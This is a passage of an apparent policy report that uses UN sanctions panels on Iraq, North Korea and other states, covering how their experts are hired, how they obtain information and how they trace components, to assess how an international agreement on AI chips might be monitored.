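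The Secretariat's own conduct was hard to defend. In December 2000, one of Sevan's division heads told him about the alleged kickbacks and recommended informing the committee. Britain asked for a written report, but the inquiry found no evidence that it arrived. The inquiry also did not find that the committee received a fuller October 2001 summary, which included copies of the side agreements. None of the Secretariat's regular reports to the Council mentioned the demands for payment.

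The US State Department thought GAO was too hard on UN management. It said that GAO had blurred the line between the Secretary-General's responsibilities and the Council's, and that better internal controls would have made no difference without political will. GAO disagreed, saying that proper controls would have exposed the weaknesses and made clear who had to deal with them.

The State Department had the better argument on smuggling, because the Council's members already knew about the trade with Jordan and Turkey and another audit would have told them little. GAO was closer to the truth on kickbacks. Retroactive oil pricing shows that the United States and Britain would act against illicit payments when they understood how a scheme worked, and officials in New York had papers that would have explained how the kickbacks worked.

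### What a chip licensing committee could borrow

A technical list would suit AI chips better than it suited Iraqi imports. Pumps and generators are hard to sort into civilian and military, whereas engineers can define an AI chip by its speed and by how quickly it exchanges data with memory or with other chips. Such a definition can fit on a page, but designers can use it to work out exactly what to avoid. After the United States set limits on chip exports in 2022, Nvidia produced versions for China that fell just within them, and the United States tightened the rules a year later. An international list would need technical staff who could amend it within weeks, and member states should be able to overrule them by majority vote.

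The list would probably save the committee less work than it did in Iraq, though. About 96 per cent of the Iraqi applications contained nothing on the list, but any order for a large AI data centre would consist almost entirely of listed goods. The committee would have to judge these orders by who was buying, and a list of products wouldn't help with that.

Quantity might help decide which orders need committee review. In December 2002 the Council told the Office of the Iraq Programme to set normal civilian consumption rates for certain medicines and chemicals. The Secretariat could approve purchases up to those rates, and only larger ones went to the committee. A chip agreement could similarly let technical staff approve, say, the first thousand chips that a buyer ordered each year. A buyer could then avoid committee review by using ten front companies to assemble a cluster of ten thousand,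 so the staff would have to check who owned each buyer.

They would also need explicit authority over price and payment, which nobody clearly had in Iraq. A customer who offers far more than the market price for chips may be buying for someone who cannot get a licence.

Goods were harder to monitor after delivery. Iraq's civilian ministries, especially the Ministry of Agriculture, bought goods, most commonly trucks, on behalf of the defence ministry, the military industry and the intelligence services. These trucks could pass every stage that the pumps went through, because they were the right trucks, arriving at the right border crossing for the ministry named in the contract. UN observers inside Iraq were supposed to see where goods went, but they had to travel with government escorts and, according to a former UN official, could not make random checks.

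A licensed chip can disappear in the same way, through resale or smuggling. Its owner can also rent it over the internet to a customer abroad without moving it from its licensed location. A licence would therefore have to impose duties that continue after delivery, such as regularly proving where the chips are and who is using them. The committee would also have less leverage over buyers than the UN had over Iraq, because the UN controlled Iraq's oil money and a chip agreement is unlikely to control the bank accounts of the companies it regulates. The committee could refuse later deliveries, but this would matter much less to a company that already has enough chips for the training run it wants than to one that needs newer chips every year or two.

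National chip licensing, as it stands in late 2026, avoids the committee problem because a single government decides. In the United States, an exporter that needs a licence applies to the Commerce Department and names the end user. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. If they don't respond within 30 days, they count as having no objection, but silence alone never produces a licence, as it could in Iraq. A department that disagrees with the outcome can take the case to more senior committees, which decide by majority, and finally to the President. The government can also change course quickly. In January 2026, without needing any other country's agreement, the Commerce Department moved applications to sell some fairly advanced chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, subject to conditions including independent testing and checks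 on customers.

Checking goods after delivery is as difficult for one government as it was for the UN. American officials visit buyers abroad to see whether licensed goods are where they should be, but there are few of these officials, and in China they depend on the commerce ministry to arrange the visits.

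## How panel experts are chosen

Governments can block the appointment of UN sanctions experts who may have to investigate them. An AI agreement would probably have the same problem. In addition, many of the people who best understand the technology would work for the companies that the agreement's experts had to monitor.

### From vacancy to appointment

A Security Council resolution sets a panel's size, mandate and end date, and sometimes the city where it will work. The Council usually leaves the mix of specialities to the UN Secretariat's Security Council Affairs Division, which consults Council members. For the Central African Republic panel in 2024, the United Nations wanted specialists in arms, armed groups, natural resources and finance, humanitarian affairs, and regional affairs. The Iran panel needed different specialists, as UN DPPA's *Maritime transport expert* (2026) shows.

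The division keeps a roster that anyone can apply to join, advertises posts for at least seven working days, and takes recommendations from former panel members. It also asks governments for names, as the United Nations (2025) did for the group on the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Council members sometimes lobby discreetly for their own nationals, according to Kapoor, and the elected members complain that nobody consults them properly about hiring.

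Vacancy notices usually require ten years' relevant experience, including three in the field, and an advanced degree or a first degree with two further years of work. The UN's generic terms require only seven years' experience. Investigative experience is not always essential. For the North Korea panel, UN DPPA's *Non-proliferation, procurement and trade expert* (2024) required experience of field research or investigations. In UN DPPA's *Missile issues and other technologies expert* (2026), a notice for the Iran panel, the same experience was only "highly desirable", while knowledge of missile technology was essential. This difference is sensible because few aerospace engineers have investigative experience. The Iran notice also required the ability to "resist political pressures".

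Shortlisted candidates have an interview and reference checks. The United Nations' *Policy Guidelines For the recruitment and administration of Consultants Serving as Experts* (2023) require serving experts who want to stay to go through a modified interview. But one of Kapoor's interviewees called the panels "institutionalized cartels" that relied on referrals and automatic reappointment.

The Secretariat then sends a slate of candidates to the sanctions committee under the no-objection procedure. Any of the fifteen members can reject a candidate without giving a reason, although most objections come from the permanent members. The Secretary-General appoints the approved experts and chooses one as coordinator. The coordinator signs the panel's letters and speaks for it in public.

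A member that cannot persuade the Council to abolish a panel can therefore try to leave it empty, as happened to the Iran panel in 2026. The United States says appointments to the Yemen and Central African Republic panels have also been delayed or refused (*Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, The Times of Israel, 2026). It blames Russia and China, but outsiders cannot check this because the committees' exchanges about candidates are confidential.

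### Pay and conditions

The UN hires experts as consultants, usually for a year at a time. This is partly to protect their independence, since someone with no UN career has less reason to please the institution. They may not take instructions from any government. They also have immunity from legal process for what they say and write in their work, which matters because they may publicly accuse people such as arms dealers.

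In other respects the terms are poor. Experts get no ordinary paid leave, although those who serve a full year may take fifteen working days off without losing their fee. They must arrange their own insurance and fly economy class however long the journey. Some of the work is dangerous. A UN board of inquiry found that militia members murdered two experts investigating in the Kasai region of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2017.

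UN rules set an expert's fee at "the minimum amount necessary to obtain the services required", and experts with similar qualifications on the same panel reportedly earn different amounts. Experts who have to move to New York can also receive $6,600 a month towards living costs, and those who move to Nairobi can receive $4,800. Experts who work from home get no such allowance. UN DPPA's *Finance Expert* offered twelve months of work on the Yemen panel, but the missile expert for Iran could expect seven. Nobody may serve for more than five years without a break of at least six months.

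Critics say these terms put off highly qualified people. The Secretariat rejected this during a 2015 review of UN sanctions, replying that all the panels had enough staff. That may well have been true, but a panel can fill its seats even when better candidates choose not to join.

Short contracts also weaken the independence they are meant to protect. The Secretariat evaluates experts when their contracts end and can draw on comments from the committee's chair and member states. Any government on the committee can also object to a reappointment. An expert who wants another year therefore has a reason not to annoy those governments.

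### Seats for the permanent members

The North Korea panel, which closed in 2024, had eight experts based in New York. They always included one from each permanent member of the Security Council, under an informal understanding reached when the Council created the panel in 2009. Experts from Japan and South Korea usually held two of the other three seats.

The South Sudan panel has five experts, who work from home. When the United Nations sought candidates for it in 2025, it listed much the same specialities as for the Central African Republic. No permanent member of the Security Council is known to have a reserved seat on the South Sudan panel, though their nationals do serve on African panels, including two of the five experts appointed to the Somalia panel in December 2022. One of Kapoor's interviewees said the large powers were always present on panels dealing with weapons proliferation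 and terrorism. The difference probably reflects how much those powers have at stake.

Reserved seats make a panel's findings harder to dismiss. Beijing cannot easily call a report Western propaganda if a Chinese expert has agreed to it. That expert can also read Chinese company records and may know which official to contact, which is useful because so much North Korean trade passes through China. Political acceptance and contacts are much harder to advertise for than language skills, which the UN can get without reserving seats. UN DPPA's *Humanitarian Expert* (2026), for example, required French as well as English.

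NK Pro's *UN Panel of Experts*, a 2020 set of interviews with five former members of the North Korea panel, repeatedly describes problems with this arrangement. One former member recalled that Chinese and Russian experts obstructed the work from inside when the panel began. Another said that when later reports noted that a couple of experts thought some information could not be corroborated further, this meant only that the information was politically sensitive or that a minority disagreed with it. Chinese and Russian former members declined to be interviewed, so their account of these disputes is missing. One of the five partly blamed the panel, saying it had come to rely too heavily on information from unnamed governments, which gave China and Russia an easy objection. The same person said that nearly every government, including South Korea's, became difficult when its own nationals or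 companies were involved.

Mixed panels also find it hard to keep secrets. The United States reportedly briefed members of the North Korea panel on how to do their work without inviting the Chinese and Russian experts, presumably because it expected them to report back to their capitals. The ban on taking instructions from governments is hard to enforce, especially when an expert hopes to return to a government job. But excluding colleagues makes it harder to agree on a joint report, because the experts have heard different things.

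Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat, had to give up his post as coordinator of the North Korea panel in April 2023 after a disagreement over his role. He later accused China and Russia of diluting the panel's reports, according to NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations*.

### Pressure and conflicts of interest

Gregory Johnsen, a scholar of Yemen, served on the Yemen panel from 2016 to 2018, according to the Sana'a Center's *Gregory Johnsen*. He blamed Russia for the loss of his post in a Politico article that year. He wrote that although a panel's independence might suggest that Security Council members had no say in its reports, this "doesn't stop many from trying" to influence them.

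Johnsen had a grievance, but others describe much the same thing. A specialist whom Kapoor consulted called it "common" for states, especially the permanent members, to press panels to weaken or strengthen their claims. Pressure to strengthen claims gets less attention, perhaps because governments that want stronger findings seldom need to block anything. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, another former member of the North Korea panel, told NK Pro that governments also pressed the Secretariat to shorten reports. One of her former colleagues warned that such treatment would make it harder to recruit the right people.

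The UN has weak rules on experts' conflicts of interest. Experts can step aside from a case, but one of Kapoor's interviewees said they do not have to, even when the case involves their own country. Under the Iran missile notice, the only disqualifying family or business tie is being a close relative of a UN staff member.

The killing of three Russian journalists in the Central African Republic in 2018 shows why stronger checks might be needed. They were investigating the Wagner Group, a mercenary force linked to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Daily Beast's *How a Man Linked to Prigozhin, 'Putin's Chef,' Infiltrated the United Nations* later reported that a man with ties to Prigozhin had applied to join the UN panel for that country and then the one for Sudan. The report relies on leaked documents and should be treated as an allegation. But such an applicant could look well qualified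 on paper, with years of field experience in the right region.

### Who could staff an AI panel

A panel monitoring AI chips and training runs would need at least four kinds of specialist. A chip supply-chain specialist could trace processors from the factory through server makers and distributors, and notice when a buyer had no obvious use for its order. A data centre engineer could judge what a site was able to run from its power supply, cooling and network equipment. A machine-learning engineer could estimate how much computation a training run had used from its records. A forensic accountant could find out who owned the buyer and where its money came from.

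The accountant would be the easiest to hire, because banks, regulators and accountancy firms in many countries employ such accountants. Data centre engineers are also fairly widespread. Engineers who have trained the largest models would be the hardest to find. Few organisations have done this work, so most candidates would have worked for a company under investigation or one of its competitors. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Most leading models also come from companies in those two countries.

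The UN usually requires ten years' experience and three years of fieldwork, which would make it harder to find experts for an AI panel. Nobody in 2026 has ten years' experience of training today's kind of large language model, because researchers published the design behind it only in 2017. Most candidates would also lack the fieldwork. An AI panel would do better to test engineers on their skills and pair them with experienced investigators.

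Pay is a serious obstacle to recruiting AI engineers. AI companies pay senior engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year or more, often partly in shares, and few would leave for a one-year contract at the lowest fee the UN could negotiate. A new treaty could remove this obstacle by not using the UN's pay rules. Eight experts at $500,000 each would cost $4 million a year, compared with about $300 million for the chips in the hypothetical cluster of ten thousand H100s, at roughly $30,000 a chip.

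Higher pay would not make these people independent. An engineer may still own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to go back. The agreement could make experts sell their shares and stay out of cases involving a recent employer. Barring anyone who had worked in the industry in the past three years would be a mistake, because it would exclude the people who knew how companies currently train models. If the panel had two machine-learning engineers from different companies, one could step aside while the other handled the case, though the second might be investigating a competitor of their own former employer.

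The UN has already recruited AI experts for its scientific panel. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommended forty people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The United States voted against the appointments, but no state has a veto in the Assembly.

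This method is attractive, but it suits a panel that does not investigate anyone. A company's researcher can help summarise the evidence on AI and jobs without passing judgment on an employer. A government that dislikes the scientific panel can ignore its reports, but it could obstruct an investigator by refusing a visa. Majority voting would fill the seats on an investigative panel, but a country that had voted against the investigators could still keep them out of its data centres.

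The limit on members from one employer would still be worth copying. The parties could also replace unlimited objections with a fixed number, as in some arbitrations where each side can strike names from a list of possible arbitrators. If thirty parties could each reject one candidate, a list of 38 names would guarantee that at least eight remained. The United States and China would probably want more than one rejection each, and each extra rejection would require finding another qualified person willing to serve.

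## Getting information without power to compel it

An expert on a UN panel can write letters, ask for meetings and read public records, but cannot issue a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence), search an office or open a container. The North Korea panel acknowledged in its 2016 report to the UN Security Council that it lacked the investigative powers of a judicial body. Almost everything a panel knows therefore comes from what people agree to tell it, what is publicly available and what its experts are allowed to see on visits.

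### From a letter to a published silence

Suppose a panel learns that a North Korean arms dealer keeps flying through a country's airports. The panel's coordinator signs a letter to that country's government, and the UN Secretariat sends it. In the letter, the panel might ask when the man entered and left, what he wrote on his visa form and who sponsored the visa. Panels also write to individuals and companies, according to Kapoor. A panel might ask a company for invoices, shipping papers and the name of its customer.

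In practice, nobody has to answer a panel's questions. According to the United Nations, the Security Council has "urged" all states to cooperate with the North Korea panel. The UN encourages states to reply promptly and to invite the experts to inspect seized goods.

The panel can send a reminder if it gets no reply, but it has little time to follow up. In the year to February 2016, the eight experts on the North Korea panel sent 748 requests, more than 90 each, but only 88 follow-up letters. They received 215 responses. If each response dealt with one request, the follow-up letters covered at most one in six of the requests that had no response.

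A panel needs the host government's cooperation to visit a country. In 2012 the panel on the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of breaking the arms embargo, and the United States, Britain, the European Union and others suspended aid. In March 2013 Rwanda refused visas to two of the panel's experts. Experts interviewed by LeBrun and Rigual said such obstruction usually has no consequences. Sanctions committees can also obstruct panels. One committee wanted a panel to look only at armed groups, and the investigators lost their travel authorisation when they tried to follow leads to government officials.

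When a state doesn't reply, a panel can at least publish that fact. 38 North's *A Familiar Story* (2017) observed that the North Korea panel began that year to note clearly when it had "yet to receive a reply". These states included Angola, Malaysia, Namibia, Uganda and China, although China had answered some requests. Publishing the lack of a reply makes it harder for a government to claim later that it knew nothing. The panel also prints some of the replies it receives, which can arrive very late. Egypt's is dated 15 February 2016, nearly four weeks after the panel had submitted its report and one day before the committee discussed it.

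### How many requests get an answer

The 2016 figures give a response rate of about 29 per cent. They combine governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, so they don't show which group responded least often. The rate probably overstates how much the panel learned, because a letter refusing to cooperate presumably counts as a response. But some recipients may have answered after the count.

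Later reports showed little improvement. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) on North Korea said that more than half of its requests were unanswered, and the UN Panel of Experts (2022) still described some states' engagement as "patchy". LeBrun and Rigual's interviewees, some of whom had served on the Libya panel, made the same complaint about supplier states but gave no figures.

### What each source has, and why it might refuse

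Manufacturers can often identify a product from its serial number, and they know who first bought it. An honest manufacturer may want to know how its goods reached an embargoed army, but it may also fear prosecution, bad publicity or the loss of a customer, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing. According to NK News, one company based in Germany refused to answer the North Korea panel's questions while Germany was chairing the North Korea committee.

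Bank records can show who really paid for a shipment, but secrecy and privacy laws in many countries stop banks from disclosing them without the customer's consent or an order from a court or regulator. A letter from a UN panel doesn't meet either condition. Panels sometimes get the records indirectly, after a national court has forced their disclosure. In Singapore, for example, the prosecution of Chinpo Shipping produced documents about how the firm had paid for services to North Korean ships.

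Ship registries record a vessel's owners and past names, and insurers may know who manages it and where it trades. The North Korea panel needed both kinds of record because the country's main shipping company kept operating despite sanctions by using foreign flags and new company names. Registries earn fees from shipowners and may not want to look closely at them. Insurers owe their clients confidentiality. The UN Panel of Experts (2019) found that global insurers were unwittingly covering ships involved in illegal fuel transfers at sea. An insurer in that position might cooperate to clear its name or stay silent to avoid a lawsuit.

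Company registers are the easiest source, because many are public. The North Korea panel looked up one firm in Hong Kong's online register without needing permission. But a register shows only what the company filed. The director may be a stand-in who has signed papers for hundreds of firms, and many countries do not publish the names of the real owners.

National intelligence services can supply information that other sources will not, such as satellite images or intercepted messages. They withhold anything that might reveal how they got it, and other governments question what they do share. In 2019 one state told the panel that North Korea had bought more than 500,000 barrels of refined fuel in 2018, which would have put it over the Council's annual limit, but another state questioned the claim. A former panel member told NK News that China has also disputed satellite images that other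 governments supplied.

Experts also turn to their own governments for help, because panels lack laboratories and specialised databases. Brewer and Nephew (2017) warn in *Improving Implementation of UN Security Council Sanctions Resolutions* that this makes a panel look less independent. Brewer had been the finance expert on the earlier Iran panel. They suggest sending samples to outside laboratories under codes that conceal where the material came from. AI monitors could do the same with a chip they suspected of having been altered.

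### Pakistan answered and Russia did not

38 North's *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016) describes two replies about the same North Korean company, which show how much the panel's access to information depends on whom it asks. The panel wanted to know how representatives of the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID) travelled. KOMID sells North Korean arms abroad and was already on the UN sanctions list.

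KOMID representatives based in Russia and Namibia passed through Islamabad and Karachi at least 28 times between December 2012 and October 2015, often together and on consecutively numbered tickets. Pakistan explained that its embassy in Tehran had issued the visas at the request of the North Korean embassy there, which had introduced the men as its economic and commercial secretaries. The United Arab Emirates gave the panel records showing that another representative had flown in from Tehran on tourist visas 16 times in eighteen months, leaving the same day each time.

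These answers largely explained how the men moved about. They were using diplomatic cover from an embassy in a third country, and nobody had checked it. The records did not show whom the men met or what they sold.

The panel also asked Russia about the movements of a suspected KOMID official at the North Korean embassy in Moscow. Russia replied that the panel had done no independent research and that American and French sanctions on the man were no reason to suspect him. It said it would cooperate when the panel had "substantial evidence". A year earlier, Russia had dismissed an inquiry about North Korean machine tools on sale in Russia because the evidence came from the internet, although that evidence included the North Korean company's own website. It had also reminded the coordinator that his job included stopping "unnecessary, unripe, and excess requests".

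Russia's request for evidence was reasonable, since a panel that demanded records based on any rumour would soon annoy governments. But only Russia could supply that evidence, and without it the panel could not take the Russian side of the inquiry any further. Pakistan's records helped a little, because they showed where some of the men based in Russia had been going.

### Why open countries can look worse

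38 North gave Pakistan and the Emirates little credit for answering. It criticised both for failing to notice what their own records showed, and pointed out that a simple web search would have exposed one of the men. It was harsher about Russia, calling its blindness "clearly willful", but had far less detail about what the North Koreans did there.

This selection effect affects all panel reporting. Suppose two countries each host ten front companies, and one country answers eight of the panel's ten letters while the other answers one. The report will describe eight front companies in the cooperative country and one in the other, and a careless reader will conclude that the first has the bigger problem. Reporting which letters went unanswered helps correct this, but it does not show how many violations the panel missed.

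Intelligence from governments can fill some of the gaps, but governments choose what to share and seldom have a reason to expose their allies. One expert told LeBrun and Rigual that some states dealt with panels according to their own interest in targeting particular groups. The information can still be accurate, but a panel may end up with extensive evidence of one side's violations and almost none of the other's.

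Monitors of an AI agreement would probably find it easier to get information about the United States than about China, the agreement's two largest parties. They could learn a good deal about American AI companies from stock market disclosures, press reports and local planning hearings, without having to ask the companies. For Chinese data centres, they would depend more on Chinese officials or on American intelligence, which China would have strong reason to contest.

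### Who holds the records on AI chips

Most of the records that AI monitors would need already exist, because companies keep them to run their businesses. The table shows who generally holds them. Reporting rules differ between countries, and no international body collects the information to check compliance.

| Holder | What its records show | What governments usually get now | What an agreement would have to require |
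|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Chips sold and their first buyers | Export licence applications and sales totals in company accounts | Sales by customer and serial number, at home and abroad |
| Chip factories | Chips made for each designer | Export paperwork and some customer checks | Output for each designer |
| Server assemblers | Which chips went into which servers | Customs and export declarations | Serial numbers and delivery addresses |
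| Distributors | Who bought the servers next | Customs declarations when goods cross a border | Every resale, including domestic ones |
| Cloud providers | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Individual customers' records, on a legal demand | Identity of large customers and size of their jobs |
| Electricity companies | Power used at each site over time | Connection requests and data for grid planning | Sites with unexplained demand on the scale of a data centre |

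Some rules come closer to what monitors would want. European Union law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except defence sites, to report their energy use each year. The chips alone in the imaginary cluster of ten thousand H100s would draw about fourteen times that threshold. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

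*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, discusses a way to check one company's report against another's. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notice before granting access to the chips. This is better than relying on the developer alone, but it would work less well for companies that train models in their own data centres, where the developer and the provider are the same firm. The brief also notes that developers could rent chips in countries outside the system.

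### Easy at the top of the chain, hard at the bottom

One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the same brief, and a few firms design most of them. Monitors could get to know the right people at each. These firms also depend on governments for export licences and have reputations to protect, so many would probably answer a polite written request. The North Korea panel once did something similar when it surveyed the world's manufacturers of nuclear "choke point" items, such as pressure transducers, about how they checked that goods reached the stated end user, according to the South China Morning Post.

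Cooperation is likely to weaken further down. A distributor may be a small firm that opened last year and will close next year, and its profit may come from not asking who the customer is. Following one chip might require answers from a designer, an assembler, a distributor and a data centre owner. If each replied at the North Korea panel's 2016 rate, independently of the others, the chance of a complete trail would be

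0.29⁴ ≈ 0.007,

or less than one in a hundred. At 90 per cent each it would be about two in three. The real figures would differ, since the large firms would do much better than 29 per cent and a smuggler's distributor might never reply. But voluntary cooperation at the top cannot make up for a missing answer lower down.

An agreement should therefore require companies to report each sale when it happens, instead of waiting for monitors to write to them, so that a record exists even if the distributor disappears. If the duty fell on governments and carried no penalty, many would probably fail to report. Fewer than half of UN member states had filed the reports due under the Iran resolutions by the time those sanctions ended in 2016, according to Brewer and Nephew. By early 2016, only 42 of 193 states had reported under the 2013 resolution on North Korea, and seven of the non-reporting states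 had sat on the Security Council in 2015.

It would be better to make the companies responsible for reporting. A distributor that did not report where its last shipment of chips went would not get the next one. Chip designers could apply this rule almost anywhere, because distributors need them more than they need any one distributor. The rule would not help much against a country that made its own chips.

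Some companies could not legally give monitors data without their government's permission. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids firms to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and officials might well apply it to treaty monitors. Governments also have security reasons for caution, since a rival could use a list of chips and their locations to find where a country does its military computing. The parties would have to specify in the treaty which records companies must hand over and who may see them, and change any national laws that prevented this disclosure.

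## Tracing components from weapons, and tracing AI chips

Once a panel of experts has a piece of a weapon, it can send the manufacturer a trace request, a letter asking who received the item with a given serial or batch number. This is much more precise than asking a government what it knows about missile parts. The manufacturer usually names another company, and the panel then asks that company the same question.

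### From wreckage to a list of makers

On 2 January 2024 a ballistic missile hit Kharkiv, Ukraine. Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case, documented the wreckage and moved it to Kyiv within a week. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, photographed it there on 10 and 11 January, according to CAR's *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024). Three experts from the UN's North Korea panel came in April, less than two weeks before the panel closed.

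The delay weakened the evidence. *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans 2026) reports that by April some areas of the rocket motor were clean and a damaged piece of rim visible in CAR's photograph had gone. (Sue and Brewer were two of the three experts.) A government accused of supplying a weapon can always claim that someone altered the evidence, so investigators need early photographs and a record of who has held each piece since.

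The experts first had to establish which country had made the missile. They compared the wreckage with pictures of a missile factory that North Korean state media had broadcast in 2023. The engine nozzle had 45 bolts around it, as in the pictures, and the rear of the missile was about 110 cm wide, compared with an estimated 92 cm for Russia's similar Iskander. Some parts had Korean letters on them. The number "112 0801" on several others probably meant 1 August 2023, because North Korea counts its years from 1912.

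The electronics were mostly foreign. Conflict Armament Research had already counted more than 290 foreign components in the missile, many less than three years old, according to its *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024). Investigators photograph each marking and ask the company named in it whether it made the part. They have to do this before asking who bought the part, because brand names can be false. One manufacturer told the UN experts that bearings with its markings came from an unrelated firm in another country. The missile contained capacitors labelled "Rnboycan", which the Japanese company Rubycon has warned customers it does not make.

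Russia's ambassador dismissed the inspection report as "classic made-to-order material" and pointed out that the experts came from Britain, South Korea and Japan. His complaint does little to weaken the evidence from the bolts and the Korean letters. The report had weaker evidence about who fired the missile, because the experts had only Ukraine's trajectory data to identify the launch site.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) later examined four more North Korean missiles from attacks in July and August 2024, one of which had a 2024 production mark (*North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine*, 2024). The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by eleven states, repeats the findings of both CAR and the UN experts, so it does not count as a third inspection.

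### What the 2012 rocket debris revealed

North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012 with its Unha-3 rocket, in breach of the UN ban on launches that use ballistic missile technology. South Korea salvaged debris from the sea. The UN Panel of Experts (2014) identified the makers of 14 types of foreign part, but only a few parts had readable serial numbers. It asked six states for help. Four sent detailed information, Switzerland promised to send some later, and the United States had not yet replied. The table combines these results with those of the UN Panel of Experts (2015).

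| Part | Number | Made in | How far the trace got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitters | 5 | United Kingdom | To a trader in Taiwan and its North Korean customer |
| Temperature transmitters | 2 | United Kingdom | To a sale by the manufacturer in 2011 |
| Voltage converters | 4 | Switzerland | No further, because they are mass-produced and easy to buy online |
| Amplifiers, a programmable chip and a video decoder | About 32 | United States | No further; the United States had no information to add |
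| Memory chips | 2 | United States and South Korea | No further; too few identifying marks |
| Resistor | 1 | United Kingdom | No further; too few identifying marks |
| Camera, interference filters and cable | 5, plus cable | China | No seller identified |
| Ball bearings | 4 | Soviet Union | No seller identified; possibly made in the 1980s |
| Pressure switches and a connector | 5 | Soviet Union | North Korea had taken them from Scud missiles |

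The panel could identify a buyer only for the pressure transmitters, which measure pressure and send the reading as an electrical signal. Their British manufacturer had sold them in 2006 and 2010 to Royal Team Corporation, a company in Taiwan that the panel already knew for illicit exports to North Korea. Royal Team told the panel that it had resold them to Korea Chonbok Trading Corporation. It had made the second sale at a trade show in Pyongyang, supposedly for the oil industry. When the panel published this, more than two years after the launch, it still did not know how the transmitters got from Chonbok to the rocket builders.

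Almost none of the parts were on the UN's lists of prohibited goods. Those lists define an item by its performance, and North Korea had bought ordinary commercial products or ones just below the limits. The ball bearings came closest, meeting some but not all of the four criteria for a banned bearing. A manufacturer could therefore legally sell a part to a distributor, and the part could end up in a rocket years later. In March 2013 the Council told states to stop any item that might contribute to the banned programmes, even if it was not listed. A year later the panel knew of no shipment that a state had stopped for this reason.

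The case led the panel to advise exporters to take extra care when selling North Korean customers four kinds of ordinary part found in the rocket, including pressure transmitters. But every manufacturer the panel contacted said it had never sold such parts to North Korea, so the warning was probably more useful to traders like Royal Team, if they were willing to follow it.

### Broken chains and shared distributors

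As with chip records, each extra seller lowers the odds of a full trace. If a part has passed through three sellers and each answers with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the trace succeeds about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³ = 0.216). Investigators with five such parts, each from a different chain of sellers, have a much better chance of completing at least one trace:

1 − (1 − 0.216)⁵ ≈ 0.70.

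In practice the chains often share a seller, so the outcomes are not independent. One distributor's silence may then end several traces at once.

But shared sellers also make incomplete traces useful. CAR sent more than 1,500 trace requests about missiles and drones found in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, drawing on records of well over 12,000 components. Its joint report with Hayes (2025), *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, says that many of these investigations, covering hundreds of supply chains, led to a handful of large distributors. An investigator who can't find the final buyer can still tell manufacturers which distributor keeps appearing.

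Like a UN panel, CAR cannot compel anyone to answer. It works with manufacturers over long periods and does not publish the unique markings it finds, which presumably makes manufacturers more willing to open their sales records. It depends on Ukrainian authorities for access and sees only part of what they recover, so its figures don't cover every missile used in the war.

In one case, CAR traced electronic parts from a North Korean missile recovered in March 2024. A European company had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, whose reported customers were three wholesalers in China. One wholesaler had taken part in China-North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and another was also a customer for parts found in missiles that September. CAR could not follow the parts from the wholesalers to the missile factory. Damien Spleeters of CAR said the last known holders of the parts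 it had traced were Chinese companies, according to the Kyiv Independent. CAR found no evidence that the Chinese authorities knew of the transactions.

A batch number can also connect weapons from different wars. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese component in the wreckage of a Shahed 136, an Iranian attack drone, in Ukraine. The UN's Yemen panel had recorded the same model of component in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer's records showed that both components came from one production batch, which it had sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017 with a Chinese electronics firm as the stated end user. Finding this link required evidence from both investigations, including the markings that the Yemen panel had carefully recorded four years earlier.

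### A chip is easy to identify and hard to find

The biggest difference between tracing weapons and tracing AI chips is that firing a weapon leaves evidence where investigators can reach it. When a missile built from smuggled parts lands in another country, that country's government has every reason to invite investigators to examine the debris. A smuggled AI chip may stay in a locked building until it is obsolete. Its owner has no reason to show it to anyone, and the host government may not want to look for it.

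If investigators got hold of an AI chip, they could identify it far more easily than a resistor. A data centre chip usually comes on a circuit board or module with its own serial number, which software can also read. Recent Nvidia data centre chips also contain a unique secret key, set at the factory, that lets the chip prove its identity by signing a message. A smuggler can move a printed label from one machine to another in minutes, but copying the key should be much harder.

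An AI chip may also be on a control list, unlike nearly everything in the Unha-3. Finding it in a country barred from receiving it could alone show that somebody had broken the rules. Investigators would still have to check when it arrived, because its owner may have bought it before the restrictions began. Manufacturers often told CAR that the parts it asked about had not been under export controls when they sold them.

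The factory has a record of which batch of silicon a chip came from, and the company that mounts the chip on a board assigns the serial number. An investigator can then trace the chip to its first customer through the records of server makers and distributors. That customer can resell the server, ship it to a third country under another description, or remove the boards and sell them separately. None of these steps automatically creates a record that the manufacturer can see.

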